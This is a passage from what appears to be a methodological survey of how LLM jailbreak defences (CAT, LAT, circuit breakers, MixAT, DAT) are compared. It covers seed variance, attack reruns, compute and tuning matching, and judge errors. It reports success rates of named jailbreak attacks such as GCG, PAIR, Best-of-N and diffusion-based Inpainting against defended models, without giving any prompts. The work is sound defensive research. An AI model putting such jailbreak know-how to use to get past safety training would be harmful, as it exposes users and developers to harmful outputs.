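The few studies that measured how much safety varies between seeds found variation from half a point to a spread of 26 points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, which tends to weaken refusals, using five seeds for each run. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of them, depending on the seed. They sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the 9-point gap comes from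 decoding.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports smaller variation. With three seeds per method on Mistral 7B and a Llama model, the standard deviation of ASR ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The 2.2-point threshold in the example above falls within this range, so a researcher may not know in advance whether to spend money on requests or on seeds.

Neither study trained models to resist attacks. *MixAT* did, and retrained its own method on Zephyr 7B with three seeds:

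| Seed | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 88.4% |
| Run 2 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 74.0% |
| Run 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% |

The ASRs look stable, but with 40 requests the whole range under PAIR is three requests. XSTest compliance varied by 26 points. The test itself added little noise, since the models answered at temperature 0 and the researchers only checked for refusals. A single run's compliance rate may be far from the method's average, so a comparison at equal compliance also needs several training runs.

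Three runs are also too few to pin down that average. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which trains detectors for prompt injection, uses the standard 95% interval for S seeds with mean z̄ and standard deviation s:

$$\bar z \pm t_{0.975,\,S-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt S}.$$

With three seeds, the multiplier t for a 95% confidence interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. For MixAT's compliance on XSTest, the interval runs from 43% to 107%. Compliance can't exceed 100%, which suggests that the formula's assumption of a normal distribution fits poorly here, but the interval's width is still a reasonable indication that three seeds leave the mean very uncertain.

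Of the main 2024 methods, LAT has some replication. Sheshadri and colleagues report means and standard errors over three random seeds, but they do not specify in the caption whether each seed was a new training run. The standard errors of 2 to 4 points on Llama 2's compliance rates, mentioned earlier, give confidence intervals of about ±9 to ±17 points. No published study appears to have retrained CAT or circuit breakers with several seeds, so the effect of chance on their published rankings is unknown.

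### Running the same attack again

Attacks that search at random can give different results when rerun on the same checkpoint. *MixAT* reports success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% for three runs of PAIR on one CAT model. The share of requests broken by at least one attack was 70%, 40% and 55%.

The PAIR results vary more than they would if chance affected each request independently. With 40 requests and an average rate of 22%, the standard deviation would then be at most 6.5 points, but it was 19. Something probably affected many requests at once, such as a change in the attacker model or the judge between runs. If so, the variance formula needs another term, which researchers can reduce only by repeating the whole attack.

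The original Zephyr model and the MixAT model varied much less under PAIR, with attack success rates of 90% to 97.5% and 0% to 2.5%, respectively. A somewhat stronger or weaker run of the attack makes little difference when a model nearly always fails or nearly always resists, so models between these extremes are the hardest to rank.

Changing the attack's seed can even reverse a ranking. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) attacks models by disturbing their internal activations, and tests three seeds on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On one of its two measures of success, the results were:

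| Seed | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 66% | 42% |
| 45 | 60% | 56% |
| 48 | 55% | 65% |

The paper describes this variation as "not substantial" and uses seed 42 for all its main results. With that seed the instruction-tuned model looks 24 points more robust, and with seed 48 it looks 10 points less robust.

A researcher who has repeated an attack can include this variation in the confidence interval with a nested bootstrap. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in text that a model has to evaluate, does this for PAIR. It resamples the attack runs and the test items with replacement 10,000 times, using the same resampled items for every condition to keep the comparison paired. The interval covers only the study's three attacker models. A comparison of training methods would also have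 to resample from several training runs.

### Responses that change from one try to the next

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent four models 876 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, the label varied across the five responses for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it varied for 12.6% to 23.6%.

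At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so its five responses to a request should be identical. They were identical on 73% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on only 18% for Qwen2.5 7B. Larsen suspects the variation comes from small rounding differences in how graphics processors handle batches of requests. The judge also varied, giving mixed labels on nine of 154 requests where Qwen's five responses matched exactly.

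These flips affect individual requests much more than they affect an ASR, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on 23.6% of requests, and the outcome never changes on the rest. On 100 requests, decoding would then give the ASR a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Some flips also don't change whether an attack counts as successful. Over all temperatures, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

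This may be why *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls hardware randomness "usually negligible" for models run locally. For some models, using a hosted service instead changed the ASR by at most 1 to 3 points. That is small compared with the variation between the attack reruns above, but large enough to matter when comparing two defences that are 2 points apart.

### Three seeds against one

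Chua and colleagues retrained HARC with three seeds and found little variation in its results. They trained each competing method with one seed. Their main table uses a single run of every method, including HARC, and they describe this as the fair comparison.

The three runs make it unlikely that HARC owes its scores to a lucky seed, but circuit breakers or DPO could still have had an unlucky one. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the difference between an average of S_A runs and an average of S_B runs has a standard deviation of

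$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{S_A}+\frac{1}{S_B}}.$$

With three runs of HARC and one of a baseline, the standard error of the difference between their means is 1.15σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal for both methods. Two runs of each would take the same number of training runs and reduce it to 1.0σ. With only one baseline run, it stays above 1.0σ however many HARC runs are added. A second baseline run would also give a rough idea of how much the baseline varies, which can't be inferred from HARC's stability.

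Variation between training seeds hardly matters for some of the results. RepBend refused 88% of XSTest's safe prompts and HARC refused 3.5%, a gap larger than any seed effect measured so far. The gap between HARC and circuit breakers on the same test was only 8 points. If circuit breakers varied as much between seeds as MixAT did, with a standard deviation of 13 points, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

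### Picking the best run

Training several models can make a comparison worse if the researcher reports only the best one. Suppose methods A and B are identical, and a researcher trains A five times and B once, then reports A's lowest ASR. A will appear better five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to have the lowest ASR. With a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, A's reported ASR will be about 4.7 points lower than B's on average.

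Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps of one training run and reporting the lowest ASR likewise selects the best of many noisy results. This can also favour useless models. In the R2D2 run described earlier, ASR was lowest while the model was still refusing every safe prompt.

*DACE* (2026), which trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other, gives means and standard deviations over three seeds for one base model, but each row of its main table shows one "representative" run. Showing a single run is harmless if it is close to the average, but readers can check this only for that base model. *DACE* also breaks down its 13-point advantage over an earlier method, MAGIC, by adding one component at a time, with a single seed for each version. The gains are 2.0, 2.8 and 8.2 points. Differences between seeds could plausibly produce the two smaller gains, and *DACE* warns that adding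 the components in a different order would change the gain attributed to each.

Tuning on the test set also favors lucky results. *MixAT* tried ten proportions of reworded prompts in its training data, with one training run and 40 requests for each. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded ranged from 5% to 22.5%, with no clear trend. If all ten models had the same true rate of 13.75% (their average) and their results were independent, we would expect the best to score about 6% by luck alone. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck because the models faced the same requests, but the 5% is still poor evidence that one proportion is better than the others.

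The usual remedy is to make choices using one set of requests and report results on another. Beyer and colleagues propose that every new dataset come with a small development set, with the full benchmark reserved for main results. Chang and colleagues split a model's responses rather than the requests, using one half to find the prompts that broke the model most often and the other half to measure how often those prompts worked.

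Testing on fresh requests removes luck in the test but not in training. If a researcher picks the best of five seeds on a development set, that model will probably do well on new requests too, because it really is better than the other four. The result supports a claim about that checkpoint, but to support a claim about the method, the researcher has to retrain with the chosen settings on new seeds and report all of those runs.

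### When a small test is enough

Many academic groups cannot afford several training runs and hundreds of requests, but small tests can detect large effects. Telling an ASR of 20% from one of 50% takes only about 39 requests per model, even without pairing. MixAT's advantage over CAT is a real example of a large effect. Across three runs of the attacks, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded ranged from 40% to 70% against CAT and from 12.5% to 17.5% against MixAT. The averages are 40 points apart, about ten times the largest standard deviation between seeds reported for an ASR in the studies above. On 240 requests, without GCG, the rates were 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

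Small tests are less useful when the leading methods score close together. In Chua and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO, RepBend and HARC all had far lower harmfulness scores than the original model, but their scores were within 0.025 of each other. The comparison used 100 requests per attack and one training run per method, which is too few to rank the three.

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. In the earlier example, the true rates are 5% and 10%, a gap of 5 points. With 100 requests per model, the observed rates must differ by at least 7 points to be significant in an unpaired test. If researchers mostly publish significant results, most published gaps will therefore be too large.

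## Matching compute, data and tuning effort

A method may also win because its developers trained it for longer, gave it more data or took more care over its settings. A fair comparison would equalise these resources, but there are at least six to consider:

- weight updates, meaning how many times training adjusts the model
- total computation, including the inner attack that some methods run before each update
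- distinct harmful examples
- retain data
- trained parameters, which may be all the weights or only a small added set
- tuning trials, meaning how many settings the developers tried before choosing one

Equalising one of these often makes another unequal, because some methods do hundreds of times as much computation per update as others.

### Counting passes for three methods

Xhonneux and colleagues measure training cost in forward and backward passes, counting each text separately. Suppose each R2D2 update uses b_r retain examples and b_h harmful ones, and the inner attack takes I steps with B candidate suffixes per step. The number of passes per update is then

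$$\underbrace{b_r+2b_h+b_h I(B+1)}_{\text{forward}}+\underbrace{b_r+2b_h+b_h I}_{\text{backward}}.$$

Harmful examples count twice because the toward and away losses each need a pass. With 224 retain examples, 32 harmful ones, 5 steps and 512 candidates, one update takes 82,816 passes, and 2,000 updates take 165,632,000. The suffix search accounts for over 99% of these passes.

CAT has no candidates to try, so each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass. The count per update is 2(b_r + 2b_h + b_h I). With 54 retain examples, 8 harmful ones and 10 steps, this gives 300 passes, or 234,000 over 780 updates. (The stated batch size is 64, so the 54 should probably be 56, but that changes the total by only about 1%.)

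Zou and colleagues give no such count for circuit breakers, but their algorithm implies one. Each text needs a forward pass through the frozen copy of the model, then a forward and a backward pass through the copy being trained. If each update uses 16 harmful and 16 retain texts, it takes 96 passes, and the 150 updates take 14,400. If the batch size of 16 includes both kinds of text, the total is 7,200.

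The next table shows what would happen if a researcher equalised one resource and left the other settings alone.

| Held equal | R2D2 | CAT | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 updates | 12.4 million passes | 45,000 passes | 14,400 passes |
| 2,400 harmful examples, counting repeats | 6.2 million passes | 90,000 passes | 14,400 passes |
| 234,000 passes | Fewer than 3 updates | 780 updates | About 2,400 updates |

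None of these rows describes a sensible experiment. With the same amount of compute as CAT, R2D2 would train on about 90 harmful examples and learn almost nothing, while circuit breakers would train for 16 times as long as intended. A single R2D2 update takes almost six times as many passes as an entire circuit-breaker training run.

### One method, several prices

Xhonneux and colleagues state that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That factor is for CAPO, which took 552,960 passes. For CAT, counting passes the same way gives a factor of 708.

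The factor also depends on which version of R2D2 is counted. The figures of 32 harmful examples per update and 2,000 updates come from Xhonneux and colleagues' reading of the public code. The original model, as described earlier, used 8 attacks per update and 500 updates. With those settings, the suffix search would take about 10.3 million passes, or 44 times CAT's total, instead of 164.5 million.

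Passes are also an inconsistent measure of compute, because a pass over a long text takes more compute than one over a short text. CAPO makes five times as many passes per update as CAT, yet Xhonneux and colleagues list 3.2 seconds per update for both. CAPO's texts are at most half as long, which explains only part of why the times are equal.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared how many forward and backward passes different training methods used on Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, while training with the embedding attack or the combined embedding and latent attack used 9 times as many. R2D2 therefore used over 700 times as many passes as the combined method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. One likely reason for the smaller gap in GPU hours is that nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which hardware can run in large batches.

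R2D2 used far more computation than training with the embedding attack, but PAIR still succeeded more often against R2D2 (6.5% versus 3.0%). The unequal computation makes this result more convincing. GCG succeeded slightly less often against R2D2 (0.7% versus 1.9%), but the extra computation could explain that.

*MixAT* claims the lowest training costs of all the methods it compares. The cost and robustness figures should come from the same version of the method, because one variant adds GCG attacks to the training. On one Qwen2.5 model, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests against plain MixAT and on 5% against the GCG variant, which needs extra compute for the GCG search.

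### A cheaper form of latent training

A method can also save computation by accepting some loss of robustness. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, made two changes to LAT. They ran the inner attack on a smaller copy of the model, with 25% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed. They also froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to its activations:

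$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

Here h is an activation, and the matrix R picks out the few directions in which the correction can change it. Training adjusts only R, W and b.

The new method cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average, from 16% on Llama 3.1 8B to 41% on Qwen2.5 3B. He and colleagues tested classifiers rather than chat models, so an attack succeeded if it changed a correct label. On film reviews, GCG's success rate was higher than with LAT on all three models:

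| Model | LAT | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14% | 33% |

The loss of robustness did not occur on two other datasets, where only Pythia was tested. GCG's success rate fell from 29% with LAT to 8% with the lower-compute method on spam detection, and from 88% to 52% on a password-matching task.

A method that uses less computation per step may not use less overall, because it may need more steps. Estimated computation can also fall by more than running time does. On Qwen, the estimate fell by 41%, but the measured time per step fell by only 12.7%.

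The study also shows why the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to cost. On Llama, CAT trained 0.56% of the parameters and LAT trained all of them, but CAT used about 10% more computation per step. He and colleagues estimate CAT's cost per step as

$$C_{\text{CAT}}\approx(4k+8)NT,$$

where k is the number of attack steps, N the number of parameters in the whole model and T the number of tokens. The attack accounts for the 4k, and it has to run through the whole network however few parameters are trained. CAT used 10 attack steps and LAT used 8. With 8 steps, the formula would make CAT about 8% cheaper than LAT, so even this small difference in settings decides which method costs less.

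Requiring all methods to train the same small number of parameters could make one of them much less effective. When He and colleagues reduced the number of directions their correction could change on Llama from 64 to 16, the GCG attack's success rate rose from 15% to 87%.

### Why one training budget is not enough

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the best-resourced study of how robustness grows with training, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, again as classifiers. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%.

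To reach the same robustness, larger models needed fewer training rounds but more computation than smaller ones. Comparing models after the same number of rounds would therefore favour the larger ones, while comparing them at equal computation would favour the smaller ones.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on training. If D is the defender's computation and A the attacker's, a straight line on their logarithmic plot means

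$$A = cD^{s}.$$

The slope s was below 1 for every model size that Howe and colleagues studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubles the training computation, the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as much computation as before. If both sides double their computation, the attacker gains ground. Larger models started from a better position, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

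They warn that experiments with fixed computation on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions. When comparing training methods, the danger is that their ranking changes with the amount of training. Suppose breaking method X takes 100D^0.3 units of computation and breaking method Y takes 50D^0.6, where D is the amount of training. With one unit of training, X takes twice as much computation to break as Y. With 100 units, Y takes about twice as much as X, and the order changes at about ten units. A paper that tested only one amount of training could accurately report either method as harder to break, depending on the amount it used.

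I made up these two curves. Howe and colleagues used only one kind of adversarial training, so their results can't show whether the curves for real methods cross. They note that attacks in the model's latent space, which use less compute, might change the slopes in the defender's favour. Comparing two methods properly would take at least three or four training budgets for each and more than one attack budget.

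### Equal cost or best effort

There are two fair ways to compare methods that need different resources. One asks which is best at equal cost, and the other asks which is best when developers tune each as well as they can. For method m with settings h, the quantities to compare are

$$r_m(C)=\min_{h:\,\mathrm{cost}(h)\le C}\mathrm{ASR}(m,h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_m^{*}=\min_h \mathrm{ASR}(m,h),$$

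counting only settings that reach an agreed compliance rate. A small company with one graphics processor needs the first. A large developer, for which even R2D2 would be a small part of the cost of building a model, may care more about the second.

Methods can be compared at equal compute without using the same settings. By Xhonneux and colleagues' formula, the single-step version of CAPO mentioned earlier needs only 138,240 passes, compared with 552,960 for the ten-step version. On Gemma 2B, it reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, though scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell slightly further. The difference in robustness is only four requests out of 40, but the one-step version may well be the better choice when compute is limited. Requiring ten steps in a comparison would overstate the compute CAPO needs.

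Comparing methods, whether at a fixed budget or at any budget, requires good settings for every method. A baseline is undertuned when researchers run it with poor settings, often because they copied the settings from another model or tried only one. Its attack success rate is then higher than it would be with good settings, which makes the new method look better than it is.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the ASR of each varies between settings with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If developers try ten settings for their own method and one for the baseline, their best model will have an ASR of about 12% on average, compared with 20% for the baseline. Trying five settings for the baseline would reduce the expected gap from 7.7 points to 1.9. Unlike the advantage from picking a lucky seed, this advantage can survive retraining because the chosen settings really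 are better, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the method.

He et al. tuned their baselines unequally. For LAT, they report the best result from a sweep over layers and attack sizes. For CAT, they list one setting for all three models. They chose the number of R2D2 rounds based on their available compute. On Qwen, GCG succeeded on 35% of examples against CAT and 10% against LAT, but some of that gap may come from tuning. The comparison between LAT and their own method is more trustworthy, since they tuned LAT and report that LAT usually won on film reviews.

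CAT was probably undertuned even in the paper that introduced it. Xhonneux and colleagues expected that better settings alone would considerably improve its trade-off between robustness and usefulness. A comparison that uses their original settings as a baseline may therefore understate how well CAT can perform.

Tuning can also take far more compute than the final run. At 3.2 seconds per update, one CAT run takes about 42 minutes, while all the experiments in the paper took at least 1,904 GPU hours. Testing the models probably used much of that time, but a developer choosing settings has to run tests too.

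If the compute budget includes tuning, a method that needs less compute per run has a further advantage because it can try more settings. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per update for R2D2. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours on one processor, enough for over 1,200 CAT runs. A developer with a fixed budget could legitimately use those runs to find better settings, but a comparison meant to show which method is best when fully tuned would be badly unfair if CAT got 1,200 trials and R2D2 got one.

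### Separating the algorithm from the data

Even with equal computation and tuning, a method may do better because of its training data. A factorial design separates the two by training every method on every dataset. In this invented example, each cell gives the ASR after training:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12% | 22% |
| Method B | 10% | 20% |

If A's developers use dataset 1 and B's use dataset 2, the published rates are 12% and 20%, and A seems 8 points better. The full table, with both methods trained on both datasets, shows that B is 2 points better on either dataset and that using dataset 1 instead of dataset 2 lowers the rate by 10 points. It would also show whether the difference between the methods depends on the dataset.

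Sheshadri and colleagues nearly filled one column of such a table by building R2D2, the embedding attack and the latent attack on the same refusal training. Hu and colleagues filled part of one row with an ablation of DAT that changes the prompts and keeps the loss. Neither study is enough to separate the effects of method from those of data across the methods compared here.

A full design with three methods, three datasets and three seeds requires 27 training runs per base model, before any tuning. Each method's settings may also need tuning separately for each dataset, or each method will have an advantage on the data its developers used. If R2D2 requires too much compute to include, a smaller design with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers would still be useful.

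A shared dataset should contain a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, so that each method can use the parts it needs. CAT and LAT need all three. Circuit breakers need the harmful answer but not necessarily the refusal, and on Llama 3 they work better without the request.

### When the data is part of the method

A serious objection to full matching is that it can remove what is being tested. Zou and colleagues describe datasets and loss functions as the two main components of circuit breaking, so training circuit breakers on requests and refusals alone would test a different method from the one they proposed. Similarly, giving CAPO retain data would remove one of its main advantages, and giving R2D2 a fixed set of attacks would turn it into ordinary refusal training.

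The objection is right about claims for a whole package. A developer who can download circuit breakers with their data and get a more robust model doesn't need to know whether the loss or the data caused the improvement, but the distinction matters to anyone who concludes that the loss is better and applies it to other data.

A reasonable compromise is to give each method the same source data, such as one collection of harmful requests and answers, and let it select or transform that data in its own way. The compute this takes should count as part of training. R2D2's suffix search is already in the count above, but the 20 minutes that Zou and colleagues report for training circuit breakers on one A100 exclude generating the harmful texts with another model. DAT also runs about 100,000 generated prompts through the target model before its first weight update, so a count that starts with that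 update would greatly understate its compute.

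## One published comparison examined step by step

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues published a comparison of DAT with earlier training methods and concluded that DAT is substantially more robust than all of them. Their comparison is more careful than most, so it is a good case for testing the premises set out earlier.

The comparison used five attacks on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with models built on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. An attack succeeded on a request if any response scored above 0.5 with the StrongREJECT judge. "Direct" means sending the unaltered request 1,000 times. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) introduced inpainting, which uses a diffusion language model to write prompts that fit a given harmful answer. The "Any" column shows the worst-case rate over the five attacks, and the last column shows the share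 of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT-GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
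| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT-GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

### What the comparison holds equal

All the Llama models share one base model, and so do all the Qwen models. Every model was tested with the same attack code, from the AdversariaLLM toolbox. The attacks had very different budgets (20 attempts for PAIR, 1,000 for Best-of-N and 1,024 for Inpainting), which matters much more for ranking attacks than for ranking defences. The appendix gives no budget for GCG.

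Hu and colleagues also report that they gave the models they trained equal numbers of weight updates and the same optimiser settings. They tuned all settings on CAT and reused them for DAT. This favours CAT, the baseline, whereas new methods usually get the better tuning.

However, the settings in the paper's appendix don't quite match this description. On Llama, CAT's learning rate was twice DAT's, and its retain loss had a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for DAT. On Qwen, DAT's inner attack took 40 steps and CAT's took 20. On both models, CAT used batches of 16 and DAT used batches of 8. Each method made six passes over its data, so with equal amounts of data DAT would have received twice as many updates. The datasets differ, so the total number of updates may still be equal, but the paper doesn't report it.

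These mismatches probably don't explain DAT's lead. In a separate experiment on Llama, Hu and colleagues varied the retain weight and the number of attack steps, and DAT consistently had a better trade-off than CAT between resisting Inpainting and answering XSTest's safe prompts. The remaining mismatches, in learning rate and batch size, seem unlikely to account for a 52-point gap.

The other baselines are less well matched. Hu and colleagues downloaded the LAT, circuit breakers and MixAT-GCG checkpoints, which their developers had trained with their own data, compute and tuning. DAT's results against these three are therefore much better evidence about the checkpoints than about the methods. There are no Qwen results for LAT or circuit breakers.

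### Four rows as a two-by-two design

DAT is CAT applied to prompts from a diffusion model, so four of the Llama rows nearly form a factorial design. The cells give the worst-case rate:

| | Without diffusion prompts | With diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without embedding attack | 100% (original model) | 88% |
| With embedding attack | 88% (CAT) | 36% (DAT) |

Each component alone lowers the rate by 12 points, and the two together lower it by 64. If their effects added up, the reduction would be 24 points, so combining the components appears to lower the rate by another 40 points.

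Most of this apparent synergy comes from scoring the worst case. CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but left Inpainting with an 88% success rate. Training on diffusion prompts alone cut Inpainting to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%. Each method alone hardly lowers the worst-case rate because the other attack still succeeds.

The average over the five attacks suggests the opposite. It starts at 60%. CAT alone lowers it by 39 points, diffusion prompts alone by 30, and both together by 50, which is less than the sum of 69. DAT also does no better against Inpainting than diffusion prompts alone. The two components seem to protect against different attacks rather than strengthen each other, which is still a good reason to combine them.

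The top-left cell is an imperfect control because the original model had no robustness training. A true control would have been trained on HarmBench's ordinary prompts with the same losses but no embedding attack. Some of CAT's 12 points may therefore come from plain refusal training. The bottom row doesn't have this problem and is the fairest test of the diffusion prompts in the table.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of diffusion prompts. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests with one prompt per harmful behaviour and on 22% with 16. In the earlier experiment, the 16 worst prompts left the rate at 61%, slightly worse than the result with one good prompt, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

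### Removing Inpainting

DAT's lead over MixAT and CAT in the worst-case rate rests almost entirely on Inpainting. Without it, the highest of the four remaining columns is a lower bound on the worst-case rate, and their sum is an upper bound:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| LAT | 15–25% | not tested |
| Circuit breakers | 56–81% | not tested |
| MixAT-GCG | 4–10% | 5–7% |
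| DAT | 8–18% | 5–8% |

On Llama, the gap between DAT and MixAT could be anywhere from 2 points in DAT's favor to 14 in MixAT's. On Qwen, they are within 3 points of each other. DAT remains at least 6 points ahead of CAT on Qwen, but their order on Llama is unclear. DAT, CAT and MixAT all stay at least 38 points ahead of circuit breakers because of Best-of-N.

*MixAT* reported a worst-case rate below 20% for its method. The new comparison is consistent with that result, since the four older attacks together break at most 10% of requests on the MixAT model. Adding Inpainting to the set raises the rate to 77%.

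MixAT's training did not include the Inpainting attack, whereas Hu and colleagues generated DAT's training prompts with the same procedure as the attack, using LLaDA 8B. Three of DAT's five developers had also worked on Inpainting. DAT's low attack success rate on Inpainting is therefore weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks in general, as is R2D2's low rate on GCG.

### Does the resistance carry over?

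One reply is that DAT was trained on HarmBench behaviours but tested on JailbreakBench. The two suites share some requests, but CAT was also trained on HarmBench, so the overlap doesn't favour DAT over CAT. The model can't have reached 32% just by memorising harmful requests.

A second reply is that resistance to attacks in natural-sounding language is valuable even if it doesn't extend to other attacks, because these attacks matter in practice. Lüdke and colleagues found that Inpainting prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary chat messages, so a filter for strange text would probably miss them. The prompts also transfer to models that the attacker can't inspect. With 100 prompts per request, they succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 13% for Best-of-N and 4% for GCG.

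Both replies are fair, but Inpainting is only one source of natural-sounding prompts. Lüdke and colleagues also had two ordinary language models write 2,000 paraphrases of each request. Against the same MixAT checkpoint used in the DAT comparison, one model's paraphrases succeeded on 12% of requests and the other's on 20%, while Inpainting succeeded on 88%. MixAT therefore does not appear to be weak against rewording in general.

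The choice of diffusion model makes an even larger difference. Against that checkpoint, Inpainting succeeded on 80% of requests with LLaDA 8B, 88% with a related model, and only 5% with Dream 7B, another diffusion model. Lüdke and colleagues attribute such differences to how much text each generator was trained on. If the DAT comparison had used Dream, MixAT's worst-case rate on Llama would have been around 5% to 15%, leaving DAT little to improve.

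The main table has no results for past-tense rewording or translation, the weaknesses that motivated DAT. The closest substitute is PAIR, which also rewords requests. On Llama, PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT, 13% against CAT and 3% against MixAT. On Qwen, the rates were 0%, 14% and 2%.

The drop from 14% to 0% on Qwen is the best sign that diffusion prompts help against an attack other than Inpainting. The drop is unlikely to be chance, but DAT's inner attack had twice as many steps as CAT's on that model, which may have contributed. PAIR was also a weak test, with only 20 attempts per request.

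### One judge in two roles

StrongREJECT both selected DAT's training prompts and scored the test. DAT therefore learns to refuse prompts whose answers StrongREJECT scores as harmful. If some of those answers were harmless, the model also learns to avoid the kind of answer that StrongREJECT wrongly scores as harmful, which would reduce its false positives in the test. CAT doesn't get this advantage, so the comparison may overstate how much real harm DAT prevents.

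With 1,024 prompts per request, even a false positive rate of 0.1% could cause 64% of requests to be wrongly counted as broken if the errors were independent. However, the table shows that StrongREJECT flagged none of the about 200,000 responses that CAT's Llama model gave to Best-of-N and direct requests, so it very rarely misclassifies that model's plain refusals as harmful answers.

Inpainting is more likely to cause false positives. Its prompts can drift from the original request to a milder question on the same topic. A model may answer that question harmlessly, but the judge compares the answer with the original request and may flag it because the topic matches. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit described earlier, used the same threshold of 0.5, and people probably confirmed only about a fifth of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged.

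Other measurements suggest that this matters for defended models. Lüdke and colleagues recorded an Inpainting success rate of 88% on the MixAT checkpoint with StrongREJECT, but 45% with the HarmBench judge. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues checked Inpainting's recorded successes against circuit breakers by hand. The rate fell from 37% to 12%, even though they had already raised the threshold to 0.8.

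If MixAT's rate in the DAT comparison were 45% and DAT's stayed at 32%, the gap on Inpainting would shrink from 45 points to 13. But DAT's rate would probably fall too, possibly by just as much. Hu and colleagues report neither a second judge nor a human check, so the size of DAT's advantage in truly harmful answers is unknown. Someone could find out with little effort by reading the flagged Inpainting responses from DAT, CAT and MixAT.

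### Usefulness at the same compliance rate

On Llama, the CAT and DAT models each answered 116 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so greater caution on that test can't explain DAT's lead. Most papers lack a comparison at equal compliance like this one. The two models' scores on knowledge and science questions also differ by at most 0.3 points. The MixAT model answered 114 safe prompts, so its comparison with DAT is nearly as good. The circuit breaker model answered 168, but its training data included XSTest.

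On Qwen, CAT answered 54.4% of the safe prompts and DAT 46.4%, a difference of 20 prompts. DAT also scored 4 points lower than CAT on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If CAT became as cautious as DAT, its worst-case rate would fall from 93% to about 90% under the rough signal-detection formula from the section on over-refusal, still far above DAT's 18%. DAT beat MixAT on both the worst-case rate and compliance, as MixAT answered only 38.8% of the safe prompts.

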